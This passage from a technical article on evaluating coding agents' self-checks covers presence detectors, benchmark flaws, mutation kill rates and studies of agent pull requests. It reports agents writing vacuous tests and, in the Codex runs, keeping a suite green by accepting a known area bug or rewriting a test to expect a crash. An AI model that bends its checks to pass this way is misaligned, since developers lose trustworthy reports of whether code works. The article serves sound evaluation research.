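If the detector checks for a division-by-zero test by searching for the error's name, the comment also meets the fifth requirement. But a single method with good assertions for all five cases would fail for having too few methods. Bob thinks the fifth requirement best separates good tests from tests that merely exist. That's plausible for an agent that isn't trying to get around the detector, since an agent that thinks of division by zero at all will probably write a real test for it.

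### Omissions and needless checks

Even a perfect detector can't produce a presence rate by itself, because the rule exempts trivial code. The evaluator also needs a set of tasks labelled as needing a check or not. An *omission* is a missing check on a task that needs one, and a *needless check* is a check on an exempt task. Suppose 60 of 100 tasks need a check:

| Agent | Checks on the 60 tasks | Checks on the 40 exempt tasks | All tasks with a check | Omission rate | Needless-check rate |
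|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tests everything | 60 | 40 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| follows the rule fairly well | 54 | 4 | 58% | 10% | 10% |
| tests almost at random | 34 | 24 | 58% | 43% | 60% |

The last two agents have the same overall share of tasks with a check, although one follows the rule and the other hardly responds to it. The agent that tests everything scores highest on that measure. Combining the two errors into one compliance score doesn't help much, because the score depends on how many exempt tasks the evaluator happened to include.

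In kuldeepb19's twelve-task comparison on Claude Opus 4.8, the second test file for the trivial health-check service was a needless check. A detector that only looks for tests would count it as a success, but it would count as an error if the evaluator had labelled the task exempt. That error is less serious than omitting a check on code that handles money, because the extra file only adds a few lines while the omission leaves the code unprotected. This is another reason not to add the two rates together.

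Tasks are hard to label because an agent can change whether its code needs a check by solving the task differently. In one of Ponytail's version 5 examples, the plain agent added a date picker by building a calendar by hand in 335 lines, while the agent with Ponytail wrote a ten-line file that reused an existing input component. The hand-built calendar clearly needs a test, but the ten-line file arguably doesn't. If graders label the delivered code, the two agents face different requirements on the same ticket, and an agent can raise its presence rate by avoiding code that needs checks. If graders label the ticket instead, they penalise the agent with the ten-line solution for omitting a test that its solution made unnecessary.

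An evaluator measuring compliance can label the delivered code, since the rule applies to that code. Comparing agents calls for labels on the tasks, which the evaluator should assign before the runs. JetBrains grouped its tasks by how much code the plain agent wrote and found that Ponytail's saving reached 31% on the big builds. It chose the cut-offs after seeing the data and warned that grouping tasks by the plain agent's output can exaggerate such a pattern. Task labels based on whether the plain agent's code needed a check would have the same weakness.

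### What Ponytail measured

Ponytail's benchmarks went through three versions, and the early ones show how a sensible-looking count can measure the wrong thing. The first used five prompts, one each for a Python function that validates email addresses, a delay that keeps a search box from sending a request at every keystroke, a sum over a column in a data file, a countdown timer for a web page, and a limit on how often users can call a web service. Each run consisted of one prompt and one reply, which the benchmark scored for correctness and lines of code.

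Colin Eberhardt, chief technology officer of the software company Scott Logic, reran it on Haiku, Anthropic's small model. He noticed that the counter included all the code in a reply, and that the model without a skill often offered several alternative solutions. He then replaced Ponytail with short instructions of his own:

| Instruction | Average lines of code |
|---|---|
| none | 108 |
| one example, no commentary or usage examples | 16 |
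| the same, plus "Follow YAGNI principles" | 10.4 |
| Ponytail | 8.25 |
| one example, YAGNI and one-liner solutions | 6.9 |

Telling the model to stop padding its answer closed about 92% of the gap between no instruction and Ponytail, so the benchmark had mostly measured how wordy the replies were.

A presence detector run on the same replies would have been prone to mistaking usage examples in the padding for self-checks, because they often sit at the bottom of a file, call the new function and print the result. Eberhardt's instruction to leave out such examples was fair for counting lines, but it might also have discouraged a model from including a real self-check.

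Eberhardt found a fault in the correctness scoring too. The search box test failed repeatedly, with and without the skill, because it assumed that the document object, which JavaScript uses to access a web page, was present. He thought that assumption was reasonable given the prompt, but it made the test a poor measure of the models. A presence detector that runs code outside its normal environment will reject good checks in the same way.

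The author rebuilt the benchmark within the month. In the June version, Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent), running Haiku 4.5, worked on twelve feature tickets in a real web application, four times each, and the benchmark scored the resulting diffs. Ponytail's revised README reported 54% less code on average and acknowledged that the earlier 80% to 94% was a ceiling for individual tasks. A prompt asking for YAGNI and one-liners cut code by 33% and kept 95% of the safety guards, while Ponytail kept 100%. Eberhardt told InfoQ that he was "really happy" with the response to his criticism.

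The June results table covers lines, tokens, cost, time and safety, but not tests. A benchmark like this can work against the one-check rule. Unless the line counter excludes test files, every line of a test adds to the diff, so an agent that omits its check gets a better score for brevity.

The author also found and documented a bug in which a start-up script loaded Ponytail's rules into the runs that were supposed to go without them. In a study of check presence, the same bug would raise the baseline's rate and make the rule look useless. JetBrains audited its own runs for this and confirmed that the rules reached the model in every Ponytail run and in none of the others. It had also tried installing the skill and letting Claude Code decide when to use it, but Claude Code never used it in ten sessions. An evaluation set up that way would have compared the plain agent with itself.

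An agent with the rules in its prompt may not follow them all, either. Ponytail's rules called for a marked comment at each deliberate shortcut, and JetBrains found one such comment in 80 runs. Some of those runs may have contained no shortcut to mark, but a count that low is a good reason to look for the checks themselves.

The version 5 benchmark was the first to report on tests. According to the scoreboard file in Ponytail (2026), it ran Claude Opus 5.5 on each of 39 tasks five times with the skill and five times without it. The tasks included feature tickets, bug fixes, security and privacy cases, and small applications, and 18 of them had hidden checks for correctness and safety. With Ponytail, 98% of risky logic came with a test, compared with 68% without it. The agents' own tests caught 66% of injected bugs with Ponytail and 46% without it.

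These figures suggest that Ponytail makes agents write more tests, but not necessarily better ones. If the project injected bugs into risky logic whether or not the agent had tested it, bugs in untested logic would go uncaught, so the overall share of bugs caught would be the presence rate multiplied by the kill rate of the tests that exist. The kill rate would then be 67% with Ponytail (66% divided by 98%) and 68% without it (46% divided by 68%), which would mean that the tests were about equally strong and the entire improvement came from having more of them. If the project injected bugs only into code that had tests, the tests got stronger, with their kill rate rising from 46% to 66%. Ponytail's README doesn't specify where the bugs were injected or what counts as risky, and refers readers to a results file dated 7 October for the method.

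These figures come from Ponytail's own developer. JetBrains tested version 4.8.4 with Claude Sonnet 5 on 80 tasks that the developer didn't choose, and measured a typical reduction in code of 15%, compared with the advertised 54%. The two results can both be right, because most of the JetBrains tasks were data and repair work, where over-building is less likely. JetBrains didn't measure tests, but the 98% figure may be just as sensitive to the choice of tasks.

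The way a benchmark averages its results also matters. The README for version 4 describes its 54% as a mean, while Ponytail's website describes it as a median. For its scoreboard, version 5 takes the median of each task's five runs and then the geometric mean across tasks, which gives more weight to extreme reductions. If an agent cuts one task to 4% of its former length and leaves another unchanged, the ordinary mean is 52% of the original code and the geometric mean is 20%. Version 5's headline reduction of 53% therefore isn't directly comparable with the earlier 54%. For checks, a median over runs would hide omissions, because an agent that left a check in only three of five runs would still have a median of "yes".

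### Lint rules and model judges

Once a detector has found checks, an evaluator can use lint rules to filter out a few kinds of empty ones without building faulty programs. Sarj's *no-tautological-expect* flags assertions in Python tests whose outcome depends only on literal values, such as `assert True` or `self.assertEqual(1, 1)`. It deliberately ignores comparisons that involve a value computed at runtime.

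That exemption prevents many false alarms, but it also makes the rule miss most vacuous checks. `assert split_bill(101, 3) == split_bill(101, 3)` compares two computed values and passes on every faulty version of the function from the previous section. The rule also misses checks that only print and assertions that never run because they are inside a loop over an empty list. Other rules cover echoed inputs and bracketed pairs, so a set of rules works better than any single one. None can catch a wrong expected value, because the form of `assert median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 3` doesn't show that the answer should be 2.5.

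Lint rules can also be too strict. A test that calls `split_bill(1, 3)` and then runs `assert True` has an empty assertion, but it would still fail if the call crashed. A lint warning is therefore a good reason for an evaluator to inspect a check, but not enough to score it as absent.

A language model can find problems in a test that a lint rule can't, such as a wrong expected median or a missing important case. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* uses model judges in a benchmark of 90 test-writing tasks from 11 real repositories. The agent submits a list of the tests it wrote, so the evaluator doesn't have to guess from file names, and Claude Opus 4.5 judges whether the list matches the submitted changes. The listed tests must then pass on the existing code and fail after the evaluator removes the code they are supposed to test. Finally, a model judge grades the tests against yes-or-no criteria written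 by human experts, such as whether a test covers re-copying a document after its timestamp changes.

The removal step gets rid of tests that have no connection with the code, but weak tests can easily get through it. `assert len(split_bill(100, 3)) > 0` fails once `split_bill` is gone, although it caught none of the four faulty versions. Even `assert True` can fail after the removal if its file imports the missing function and crashes. Telling strong tests from weak ones therefore depends mostly on the judge and the experts' criteria.

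The judge's accuracy at this matters a great deal, and the benchmark's design only partly establishes it. Experts at Scale Labs made sure that several model judges graded each criterion consistently. That rules out vague criteria and erratic judges, but several models can make the same mistake. The criteria also concern which cases the tests cover, so a judge that applies them as written would pass a test that covers the right case with a weak assertion.

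A judge's overall score for a delivery is even less informative about the check. In the twelve-task comparison by kuldeepb19, two judges scored each pair of programs without knowing which agent wrote which. They rated the shorter code about one point lower on a ten-point scale, with the largest losses in robustness and readiness for production. Because those scores cover the whole delivery, a good program with an empty test could easily beat a mediocre one with a strong test. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, graded code and tests separately in its *Research Update* (2025). Each change proposed by an agent got one yes-or-no score for missing or incorrect core functionality and another for inadequate tests.

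*TDD inside the agent loop* describes a workflow in which the agent writes a failing test, a person confirms that it tests the intended behaviour, and the agent then writes the code. The reviewer at least sees the expected value before there is an implementation to copy it from, but reviewing hundreds of runs this way is hard.

An evaluator can measure a model judge's accuracy on checks of known strength. The 100-cent and 101-cent checks for `split_bill` would make a suitable pair because they look nearly identical, but one kills three faulty versions and the other kills four. A judge that can't reliably pick the stronger check in such pairs may still be useful for finding tests with no real assertion, but evaluators shouldn't use its scores in place of a kill rate.

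## Running the check against correct and faulty code

To measure a kill rate, an evaluator can get correct and faulty programs from a purpose-built collection, a mutation tool or a real project's history, and the choice affects the result.

### Three programs for each specification

The simplest purpose-built collection comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For a pilot challenge in test-writing, NIST (2025) prepared 50 specifications of small Python programs, partly adapted from two older sets of programming exercises. Forty are "simple", with one function of at most 15 lines, and ten are "extended", with one or two functions of at most 30 lines each. A competing system receives the specification and returns a pytest file, which NIST runs on three programs that the system never sees. The first is correct, the second contains an error, introduced by mutation,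 that shows up on some valid input, and the third is the correct program without many of the checks that reject inputs of the wrong type or value.

NIST's worked example is a function that adds two integers and must raise a `TypeError`, Python's error for a value of the wrong type, if either input isn't an integer. The sample test, slightly shortened, is this:

```python
def test_add():
    assert add(2, 3) == 5
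    with pytest.raises(TypeError):
        add("abc", 5)
```

The test passes on the correct program and fails on the mutated one, which returns `x + 2*y` and so gives 8. But it also passes on the program without type checks. The test was meant to catch that fault, but its input can't reveal it, because Python itself raises a `TypeError` when code tries to add text to a number. The inputs "abc" and "def" would have exposed the fault, since Python joins them into "abcdef" without raising an error.

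NIST calculates five scores for each system and prompt:

1. the percentage of problems with correct tests, meaning tests that pass on the correct program
2. the percentage with correct tests that also catch the mutated error
3. the percentage with correct tests that catch both faulty programs
4. the percentage that do all this and run every line of the correct program
5. the average line coverage of the correct tests.

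Each score applies to the whole test file, so one wrong assertion makes the file incorrect. If each assertion independently had a 98% chance of being right, a file with ten would be correct only about 82% of the time. More assertions can catch more faults, but they also make the file more likely to be incorrect. A system limited to one small check would face less of that risk.

According to the scoreboard notes on NIST's *GenAI* page, the detection columns count only programs with correct tests. Suppose a system writes correct test files for 25 of the 50 problems, and all 25 catch the mutated error. Its detection rate is 50% of all problems but 100% of the problems with correct tests. Publishing the counts would show which denominator was used.

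NIST scheduled preliminary results for September 2025 and, after a second round, for March 2026. Between the rounds, it rewrote the specifications because they left the correct output unclear for some edge cases, just as the `split_bill` specification doesn't determine who pays the extra cents. Evaluators should expect the same problem in larger tasks, since it occurred even with functions this small.

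With only one mutated program per specification, a test's kill rate is either 0 or 1. Averages over 50 problems can separate systems whose scores are far apart (a score of 70% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points), but they can't show how strong any one test is.

### From a bug report to a failing test

Every bug fix in a real project leaves one version of the code with the bug and one without it, so nobody has to invent faulty programs. *SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2024) used such pairs to grade tests. The pairs came from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix reported bugs in 12 popular Python projects. The model received the bug report and the unfixed code, and had to write tests that reproduce the bug instead of fixing it.

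A test reproduces the bug if it fails before the developers' fix and passes after it. Such a test is usually called *fail-to-pass*. An attempt succeeds if it contains at least one fail-to-pass test and no test that fails on the fixed code. Running the tests on the fixed code therefore measures their validity, and the unfixed code serves as the one faulty program.

A test must both fail on the unfixed code and pass on the fixed code. Failing on the unfixed code isn't enough, because a test that has a syntax error or calls a function incorrectly also fails there. LIBRO, a specialised test generator, wrote at least one failing test for 60% of the bugs, but a fail-to-pass test for only 15%. So for three quarters of the bugs for which LIBRO wrote a failing test, none of its failing tests passed once the bug was fixed. An agent can check that its test fails by running it before fixing anything,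 but confirming that the test passes on fixed code requires a correct fix.

Mündler and colleagues also measured *change coverage*: of the lines changed by the developers' fix, the share that the new tests run. It excludes lines that no test ever runs, such as documentation. The best agent's change coverage was 69% on the bugs it reproduced and 18% on the others. Even the developers' own tests reached only 72%. Low change coverage helps explain why a test failed to reproduce a bug.

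The best agent was SWE-Agent using GPT-4, with an instruction to run its tests before submitting them. It reproduced 18.5% of the bugs, compared with 15.9% without the instruction.

The researchers then had SWE-Agent write both fixes and tests, and threw out every fix that failed one of the agent's own tests. Of the remaining fixes, 47.8% were correct, more than double the share before filtering. But the filter kept only 20% of the correct fixes. SWE-Agent had fixed 50 of the 276 bugs in the smaller edition of the benchmark. At those rates, the filter would leave about 21 fixes, ten of them correct, and discard 40 correct ones.

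This result shows that an agent's own tests can give some evidence about its code. But the agent had a bug report, which described the right behaviour independently of anything it had written. In a smaller experiment on 172 bugs, GPT-4 succeeded on 8.1% when it had the report and some retrieved files, and on 10.5% when it also saw a proposed fix, whether the fix was right or wrong. The comparison is weak because there were so few successes, but it suggests that wrong code harms a test less when a separate description of the right behaviour is available. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the model that asserted that "abc" and "abc" were unequal had been working from the buggy function.

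Scores have risen a lot since 2024. A March 2026 copy of the SWT-Bench leaderboard lists a system from Mistral AI at 89.1% and IBM's e-Otter++ at 52.5%, apparently in separate rankings. The 52.5% is safer to compare with the old 18.5% because both are in the same list. A note on the leaderboard also mentions stand-alone scripts that reproduce a bug outside the project's test framework. This format is easier to get right and is close to Ponytail's `demo()`.

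Bug fixing has improved even more. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that the best agent fixed 97% of a screened set of 500 bugs as of 1 September. If a filter as strict as the one from 2024 ran on 100 such fixes, it would discard about 78 correct ones to remove at most three wrong ones. Agents will be right less often on unfamiliar code than on these old public bugs, but valid checks matter more as agents improve.

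### Many tests or strong tests

A bug fix supplies only one fault. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) used mutants to compare whole test suites written by agents with those written by developers. They collected 240 open-source projects of up to 10,000 lines, 80 each in Python, C++ and Rust. They renamed identifiers to make models less likely to recall the original tests, deleted those tests, and asked three agents to write new ones without network access. Each project had at most 120 mutants.

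The researchers also looked for vacuous tests by replacing each function with a *stub*, which has the same name but does nothing useful. A test that still passes isn't checking what the function does. The table gives averages per project.

| Author of the tests | Mutants killed | Lines covered | Tests written | Mutants killed per test | Tests that pass on stubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 81.8% | 92.6% | 299 | 0.33 | 13.5% |
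| Cursor with Grok 4.6 | 77.6% | 91.3% | 162 | 0.48 | 12.3% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.4% | 87.3% | 47 | 1.59 | 8.1% |
| developers | 62.5% | 76.2% | 263 | 8.40 | 10.7% |

All three agents killed more mutants and covered more lines than the developers, but their lead was smaller on larger projects. On projects of under 1,000 lines, the agents killed 84% to 86% of the mutants and the developers killed 67%. On projects of 5,000 lines or more, Claude Code killed 75%, Codex 55% and the developers 57%.

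Pasternak and colleagues conclude that much of the agents' advantage comes from writing more tests. A few enormous Python suites raise the developers' average to 263 tests, which obscures this difference. The developers averaged 49 tests in C++ and 60 in Rust, while Claude Code averaged 219 and 165.

In the column for mutants killed per test, developers score five to 25 times as high as agents, which exaggerates how much better the developers' tests are. The developers' figure is high mainly because of C++, where they killed 21.3 mutants per test. In Python they killed 1.41, not far above Codex's 1.11. The measure also divides the suite's kills by the number of tests, so a suite scores lower when its tests kill the same mutants. Four copies of the 101-cent check for `split_bill` would together kill four faulty versions and score one kill per test, although each copy kills all four by itself.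 Similarly, with 120 mutants, a suite of 300 tests can't score above 0.4 however strong the tests are. An agent that had to deliver only one test would presumably pick one of its better ones.

The stub results apply more directly to a single check, because the researchers ran each test separately. Roughly one agent-written test in ten passed when the functions did nothing, even though the prompt had told the agents not to write tests that assert nothing. The developers' tests passed about as often. Some of these tests may be legitimate, since a function that does nothing can still give the right answer for an empty input. Stubs are a better filter than removing the code altogether, as Scale Labs does, because the test file can still import the function. But tests with weak assertions can get through both filters.

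Neither stubs nor mutants can show that an expected value is wrong if the project's own code is the reference. Pasternak and colleagues examined records of 675 Codex runs and found that 75 (11.1%) had a flawed expected result in their finished tests. In a geometry library, the agent noticed that the code calculated the area of a circle as 2πr² instead of πr², but its test still required an area of 8π for a circle of radius 2. In a river-modelling library, the agent first expected the error message the code was supposed to give for missing inputs. When the program crashed with a different error, the agent rewrote the test to expect that error instead.

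The prompt required a passing suite and forbade changes to the source, so an agent that found a bug could keep the suite green only by accepting the bug or leaving it untested. But the circle test counts as valid in this design because it passes on the project's code. If a mutation happened to correct the formula, the test would fail, and that failure would count as a kill. An evaluator of single checks needs an independently verified reference solution.

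A more specific prompt may be a partial remedy. Codex did not try to measure coverage in 376 of the 675 runs. When the researchers gave it a prompt on 41 projects that asked for a coverage report and for expected values derived from a contract or an independent calculation, the mutation score rose from 70.0% to 73.6%. The gain could be partly chance, because the comparison is between one run and an average of three.

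An agent given an existing test to copy won't necessarily produce a good one either. In one study, agents translated the C++ tests of 50 projects into Rust, alongside a Rust version of the code. The original tests killed 56% of mutants on average, and the translations killed 49% to 51%. The translated suite killed a smaller share than the original in 55% of projects, and the largest drop was nearly 70%. The mutants aren't identical in the two languages, so they may account for some of the difference. Even so, the kill rate needs to be measured again after a test is translated.

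### What one test catches

*TestEvo-Bench* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2026) comes closest to measuring the strength of one agent-written test in a real project. Its 1,255 tasks come from open-source Java projects. In 746 tasks, developers changed the code and added tests for the new behaviour, and the agent has to write such tests. In the other 509, the change broke existing tests, and the agent has to update them.

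A new test succeeds if it passes on the new code and fails on the old. In one task, a library function looks for a call to `eval` in text. The old version found the call only if it was the whole text, and the new version also finds it inside longer text. A test that tries only "eval(test)" would presumably pass on both versions. The developers' test included a longer expression that ends with the call, and only the new version accepts that expression.

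Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote tests that failed on the old code and passed on the new code 77.5% of the time. Another 19.9% of their tests passed on both the old and new code and so didn't test the change, although the prompt had explicitly told the agents to avoid this. Only about 3% failed to compile or failed on the new code, so the agents evidently had little trouble writing tests that pass.

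A test can meet this criterion without a useful assertion, because Wang and colleagues count a compile error on the old code as a failure. If the change adds a new function, any test that calls it won't compile on the old code, and so meets the criterion even if its assertion is always true. The mutation results are therefore more informative. The researchers mutated only the lines that the change had added, ran each test on its own, and used at most ten mutants per source file. Averaged over tasks, a new test killed 56% of its mutants. With the counts pooled, the figure is 50%, or about four mutants out of eight.

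This is respectable for one test. On the same tasks, the developers' tests killed 54% to 55% of the mutants. Neither figure is likely to reach 100%, because some surviving mutants may be equivalent to the original, and a typical task has two or three tests that each cover part of the new behaviour. If an agent leaves only one check, that check would have to cover all of it.

By the earlier formula, passing a check with a kill rate of 0.56 raises the probability that the code is correct from 0.70 to 0.84. This assumes that the check is valid and, optimistically, that it catches the agent's own errors as often as it catches mutants.

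About four in five of the new tests that passed on the new code failed on the old code, but they killed only 56% of the mutants. A missing feature is easier to detect than a slightly wrong one. An evaluator who used only the old code as the faulty program would therefore overestimate how well these tests catch faults.

Updated tests killed fewer mutants, 45% on average, and were one or two points weaker than the developers' versions. Under Ponytail's version 5 rules, an agent should update any tests its change breaks, so these tests also need grading. An old test may compile and pass after a small repair but barely test the new behaviour.

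### Grading one check

The following procedure grades one check delivered with one solution. The evaluator needs a reference solution, a set of faulty programs and hidden tests, which are the evaluator's own tests of the delivered solution. The agent never sees the hidden tests.

1. Save the agent's finished work and run its check on its own solution. Record whether the check passes, fails an assertion or stops for another reason.
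2. Run the check on the reference solution.
3. If it passes there, run it on each faulty program and calculate the kill rate.
4. Run the hidden tests on the agent's solution.
5. Combine the results of steps 1, 2 and 4, and report the kill rate separately.

| Check on the agent's solution | Check on the reference | Hidden tests on the agent's solution | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| passes | passes | pass | right code and a valid check |
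| passes | passes | fail | valid check that missed the agent's bug |
| passes | fails | fail | self-confirming check |
| passes | fails | pass | check that depends on a choice the task left open |
| fails | passes | fail | check that caught a bug the agent delivered anyway |
| fails | passes | pass | bug that the hidden tests missed |
| fails | fails | pass | wrong expected value |
| fails | fails | fail | wrong code and an unusable check |

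For example, an agent might deliver the version of `split_bill` that gives the whole remainder to the first person, with the check for 100 cents. The check passes on both the agent's solution and the reference, but the agent's solution fails hidden tests with larger remainders, so the check is valid but missed the bug.

#### Making the programs interchangeable

The explanations in the table hold only if the check can run on the reference. If an agent names its function `divide_bill` and the reference names it `split_bill`, the agent's check will crash on the reference, and the crash will look like a failed check. NIST avoids this by specifying the function's name and parameters and the line that imports it. An evaluator can do the same in the task description, but this makes the task less like ordinary work.

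Ponytail's self-checks have a further complication, because `demo()` is in the same file as the code it tests. In Python, the evaluator can replace the function while leaving the check alone:

```python
import solution, reference
solution.split_bill = reference.split_bill
solution.demo()
```

Python looks up `split_bill` when `demo()` runs, so the check now calls the reference. If the check is in a separate test file, the evaluator has to replace the function before loading the test. A stub is a useful first replacement. If the check passes on a stub, either the check is vacuous or it is still running the agent's code because the replacement didn't take effect.

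When a task leaves the design open, the agents' solutions may not share a common interface. The evaluator can then use each agent's own solution as the reference and plant faults in it, if it passes the hidden tests. If it fails, someone has to repair it with as few changes as possible and use the repaired copy. This approach takes more work and gives each agent a different set of faults, which makes the kill rates harder to compare.

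#### Ruling out accidental failures

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, perhaps because it depends on the clock, a network or data left over from another test. Mündler and colleagues dropped 311 of their 2,294 tasks because the developers' own tests didn't run reliably on the fixed code. The causes included web requests that occasionally returned server errors, faulty set-up and slow tests that ran out of time. Wang and colleagues start a new Java process for every test, so nothing left in memory by one test can affect the next.

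Even rare random failures can distort a kill rate, because the evaluator runs the check so many times. If a check fails at random in 2% of runs, it has a one-in-three chance of falsely appearing to kill at least one of 20 faulty programs. Running it five times on the reference would usually miss the problem, since all five runs would pass about 90% of the time. Repeating each apparent kill works better, because a random failure recurs only once in 50 attempts.

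Some mutants contain endless loops, so each run also needs a time limit. Pasternak and colleagues count a test that hangs on a mutant as a kill. The limit should be several times longer than the check takes on the reference, or timeouts caused by a busy machine will count as kills.

#### Choosing the faulty programs

Stubs and old versions show whether a check notices missing behaviour. Mutants show whether it notices small slips, and NIST's programs without type checks show whether it notices omissions. Since one check can do well on some of these and badly on others, the evaluator should report a kill rate for each kind of faulty code.

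The most relevant faulty programs are probably failed attempts by the same model. The evaluator can have an agent do each task several times, use hidden tests to find the wrong solutions, and run the check from each attempt on the wrong solutions from the others. These programs contain mistakes the model actually makes. Because the agent never ran this check on them, they also avoid the selection effect that arises when an agent fixes its code until its own check passes. A low kill rate on these programs but a high one on mutants would suggest that the model's checks and code reflect the same misunderstandings. The evaluator should remove duplicates first, since ten attempts may all contain the same bug. A strong model may also fail too rarely to supply many programs.

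#### Treating hidden tests as fallible

The hidden tests can be wrong too. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed 40 bugs in SWE-bench Verified that none of five leading submissions had fixed. It judged 14 of them invalid because the bug report was unclear or the hidden tests were too restrictive, even though the benchmark's makers had already screened the set. If hidden tests wrongly reject a correct solution, its valid check is counted in the row for checks that missed a bug. Hidden tests can also be too lenient and miss a bug that the agent's check finds. It is therefore worth reading the cases where the check and the hidden tests disagree, starting with those where the check fails on the agent's solution and passes on the reference.

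#### Reporting the results

Two hypothetical agents show why the evaluator should publish the whole table. Each did 100 tasks that needed a check, and no check failed on the agent's own solution.

| Result | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| right code, valid check | 60 | 60 |
| wrong code, valid check that missed the bug | 5 | 22 |
| wrong code, self-confirming check | 20 | 3 |
| right code, invalid check | 5 | 5 |
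| no runnable check | 10 | 10 |
| kill rate of valid checks on mutants | 0.85 | 0.35 |

The agents have the same presence rate, 90%, and the same share of tasks with right code and a valid check, 60%. For each agent, 25 wrong programs passed their own checks, so a developer who relied on those checks would have been misled equally often, even though Agent A scores far better on mutants. Agent A usually picks revealing inputs but works out the expected value from the same misunderstanding that produced the bug, so it needs expected values from an independent source. Agent B's expected values are mostly correct, but its inputs are too easy, and a prompt that asks for harder cases might be enough to fix that.

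## Tests in pull requests written by coding agents

Most of the agents in the previous section had instructions to write tests. In ordinary work, the developer decides what to ask for, and researchers usually can't see those instructions. They can still see the result in public repositories, mainly through pull requests. A pull request proposes a set of changes to a project. Other people can read the changes, comment and ask for revisions before somebody merges the pull request or closes it without merging.

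### Finding agents' pull requests

Many of these studies use AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests from five agents: Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) describes how the dataset's creators searched GitHub for traces of each agent. For example, they looked for branches (separate lines of work in a repository) whose names begin with `codex/` or `copilot/`, and for Devin's bot account. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026) report in *AIDev* that the dataset contains 932,791 pull requests, including a curated subset of 33,596 from repositories with more than 100 stars.

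*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) reports that the curated subset covers December 2024 to July 2025 and that 65% of its pull requests come from Codex. Claude Code contributed only 459. An average over the whole subset therefore mostly describes Codex as it was in mid-2025, several model generations ago.

The search misses agent work that developers submit from branches with ordinary names or discard before opening a pull request. The reason for a test is also usually unknown. The agent may have added it unprompted, the developer may have asked for it, the project's rules may require it, or a person may have written it.

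### How often tests accompany code

Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, started with 8,469 Java and Python pull requests from AIDev. They kept the 532 in Java and 4,350 in Python that changed Java or Python code, not counting comments. Of these, 4,387 changed non-test code, and 2,176 of those (49.6%) also changed a test file. The other 495 changed only tests.

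Some of the other 50.4% of pull requests may not have needed a new test, so that figure isn't an omission rate. For example, a developer who reorganises code without changing its behaviour can rely on the existing tests. The 49.6% also includes pull requests that only edited old tests. About a quarter of all the pull requests that changed tests added no new ones.

*Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) breaks these rates down by agent for AIDev's curated subset, unlike Dipongkor and colleagues' study. Haque and colleagues count a pull request if it adds or edits at least one test file, identified by its name or folder. The table's rates for January to July combine their monthly figures and are approximate.

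| Agent | Pull requests, January to July 2025 | With a test file | With a test file, July only | New features with a test file | Bug fixes with a test file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 459 | 49% | 55% | 58% | 45% |
| Codex | 21,799 | 46% | 58% | 55% | 36% |
| Copilot | 4,970 | 42% | 44% | 48% | 46% |
| Devin | 4,762 | 31% | 34% | 33% | 40% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 25% | 23% | 30% | 27% |

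Haque and colleagues found that agents with more feature work and bug fixes tended to include tests more often than agents with more documentation work. The type of work doesn't explain the whole gap, since Claude Code included tests nearly twice as often as Cursor on new features alone. Across all agents, the share of pull requests with tests rose from 31% in January to 52% in July. Codex, which first appears in May, accounts for much of the rise, because its rate went from 31% to 58% in two months.

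The 52% for July and Dipongkor and colleagues' 49.6% have different denominators, because Haque and colleagues include pull requests that change only documentation, few of which need a test. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, counted commits, the individual sets of changes that developers save in Git, so their results aren't comparable with either figure. They found that 23% of agents' commits touched a test file, compared with 13% of other commits. A pull request often contains several commits. If one of three touches a test, the pull request counts as tested, but only a third of its commits do.

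Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) provide the closest match in *Testing with Coding Agents*. They collected 114,134 merged Java pull requests from 391 repositories, dated January 2025 to April 2026, and classed 18,375 as agent-supported because a branch name, label, author or co-author pointed to one of the five agents. Their figures imply that 56% of the agent-supported pull requests that changed production code also changed tests, compared with about 47% in Dipongkor and colleagues' Java sample. The difference may arise because newer agents test more, since 40% of the agent-supported pull requests date from the last two months of the period. But the projects also differ, and Milanese and colleagues include only merged pull requests.

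Their study also shows how much the choice of projects can distort a comparison with human developers. Across all repositories, 60.1% of agent-supported and 59.4% of human-authored pull requests changed test code, but developers used agents more in projects that tested less. When the researchers compared pull requests of equal size within the same project, the rates in a typical repository were 55.0% with an agent and 45.8% without one. The difference was largest for changes of a few dozen lines, with rates of 56.4% and 43.8% at 50 lines.

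Even this comparison can't isolate the agent's own tendency to change tests. Developers may give agents the tasks that are easiest to test, and the "human-authored" group probably includes some agent work that left no trace. Results also varied by project, with agent-supported pull requests changing tests more often in 272 repositories and less often in 114.

### When the tests arrive

A test in a finished pull request may have been added after the agent's first submission. Haque and colleagues reconstructed the order of the commits and found that 96% of Codex's pull requests with tests touched all their test files in the first submission, compared with 58% of Devin's. Another 24% of Devin's had no test file until later. The researchers couldn't tell whether an agent or a person made the later commits, so a count based on Devin's finished pull requests may include tests that a reviewer requested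 or wrote.

Many early tests also needed more work. When the first submission included test files, later commits changed them in 59% of cases for Devin, 45% for Copilot and 4% for Codex. Codex's low figure could mean that its tests were good or that few people looked at them.

Deciding when the first submission ends is difficult. Copilot opens a pull request before it starts work, and in 99% of its pull requests with tests, the commits at that point changed no files. An evaluator who inspected the code when the pull request opened would have put Copilot's presence rate near zero. Haque and colleagues instead treated the first submission as ending when Copilot's work was marked ready or somebody requested a review.

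### How much of the change the tests run

Dipongkor and colleagues measured coverage on merged pull requests that changed non-test code. They could build and run 10 of 14 eligible Java repositories and 34 of 55 in Python, which gave 213 Java and 1,664 Python pull requests. For each one, they calculated the share of added executable lines that the tests ran. If the pull request changed any tests, they repeated the measurement without the test changes.

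| | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| added lines run by existing tests, all pull requests | 61.5% | 27.0% |
| pull requests with test changes | 64 | 605 |
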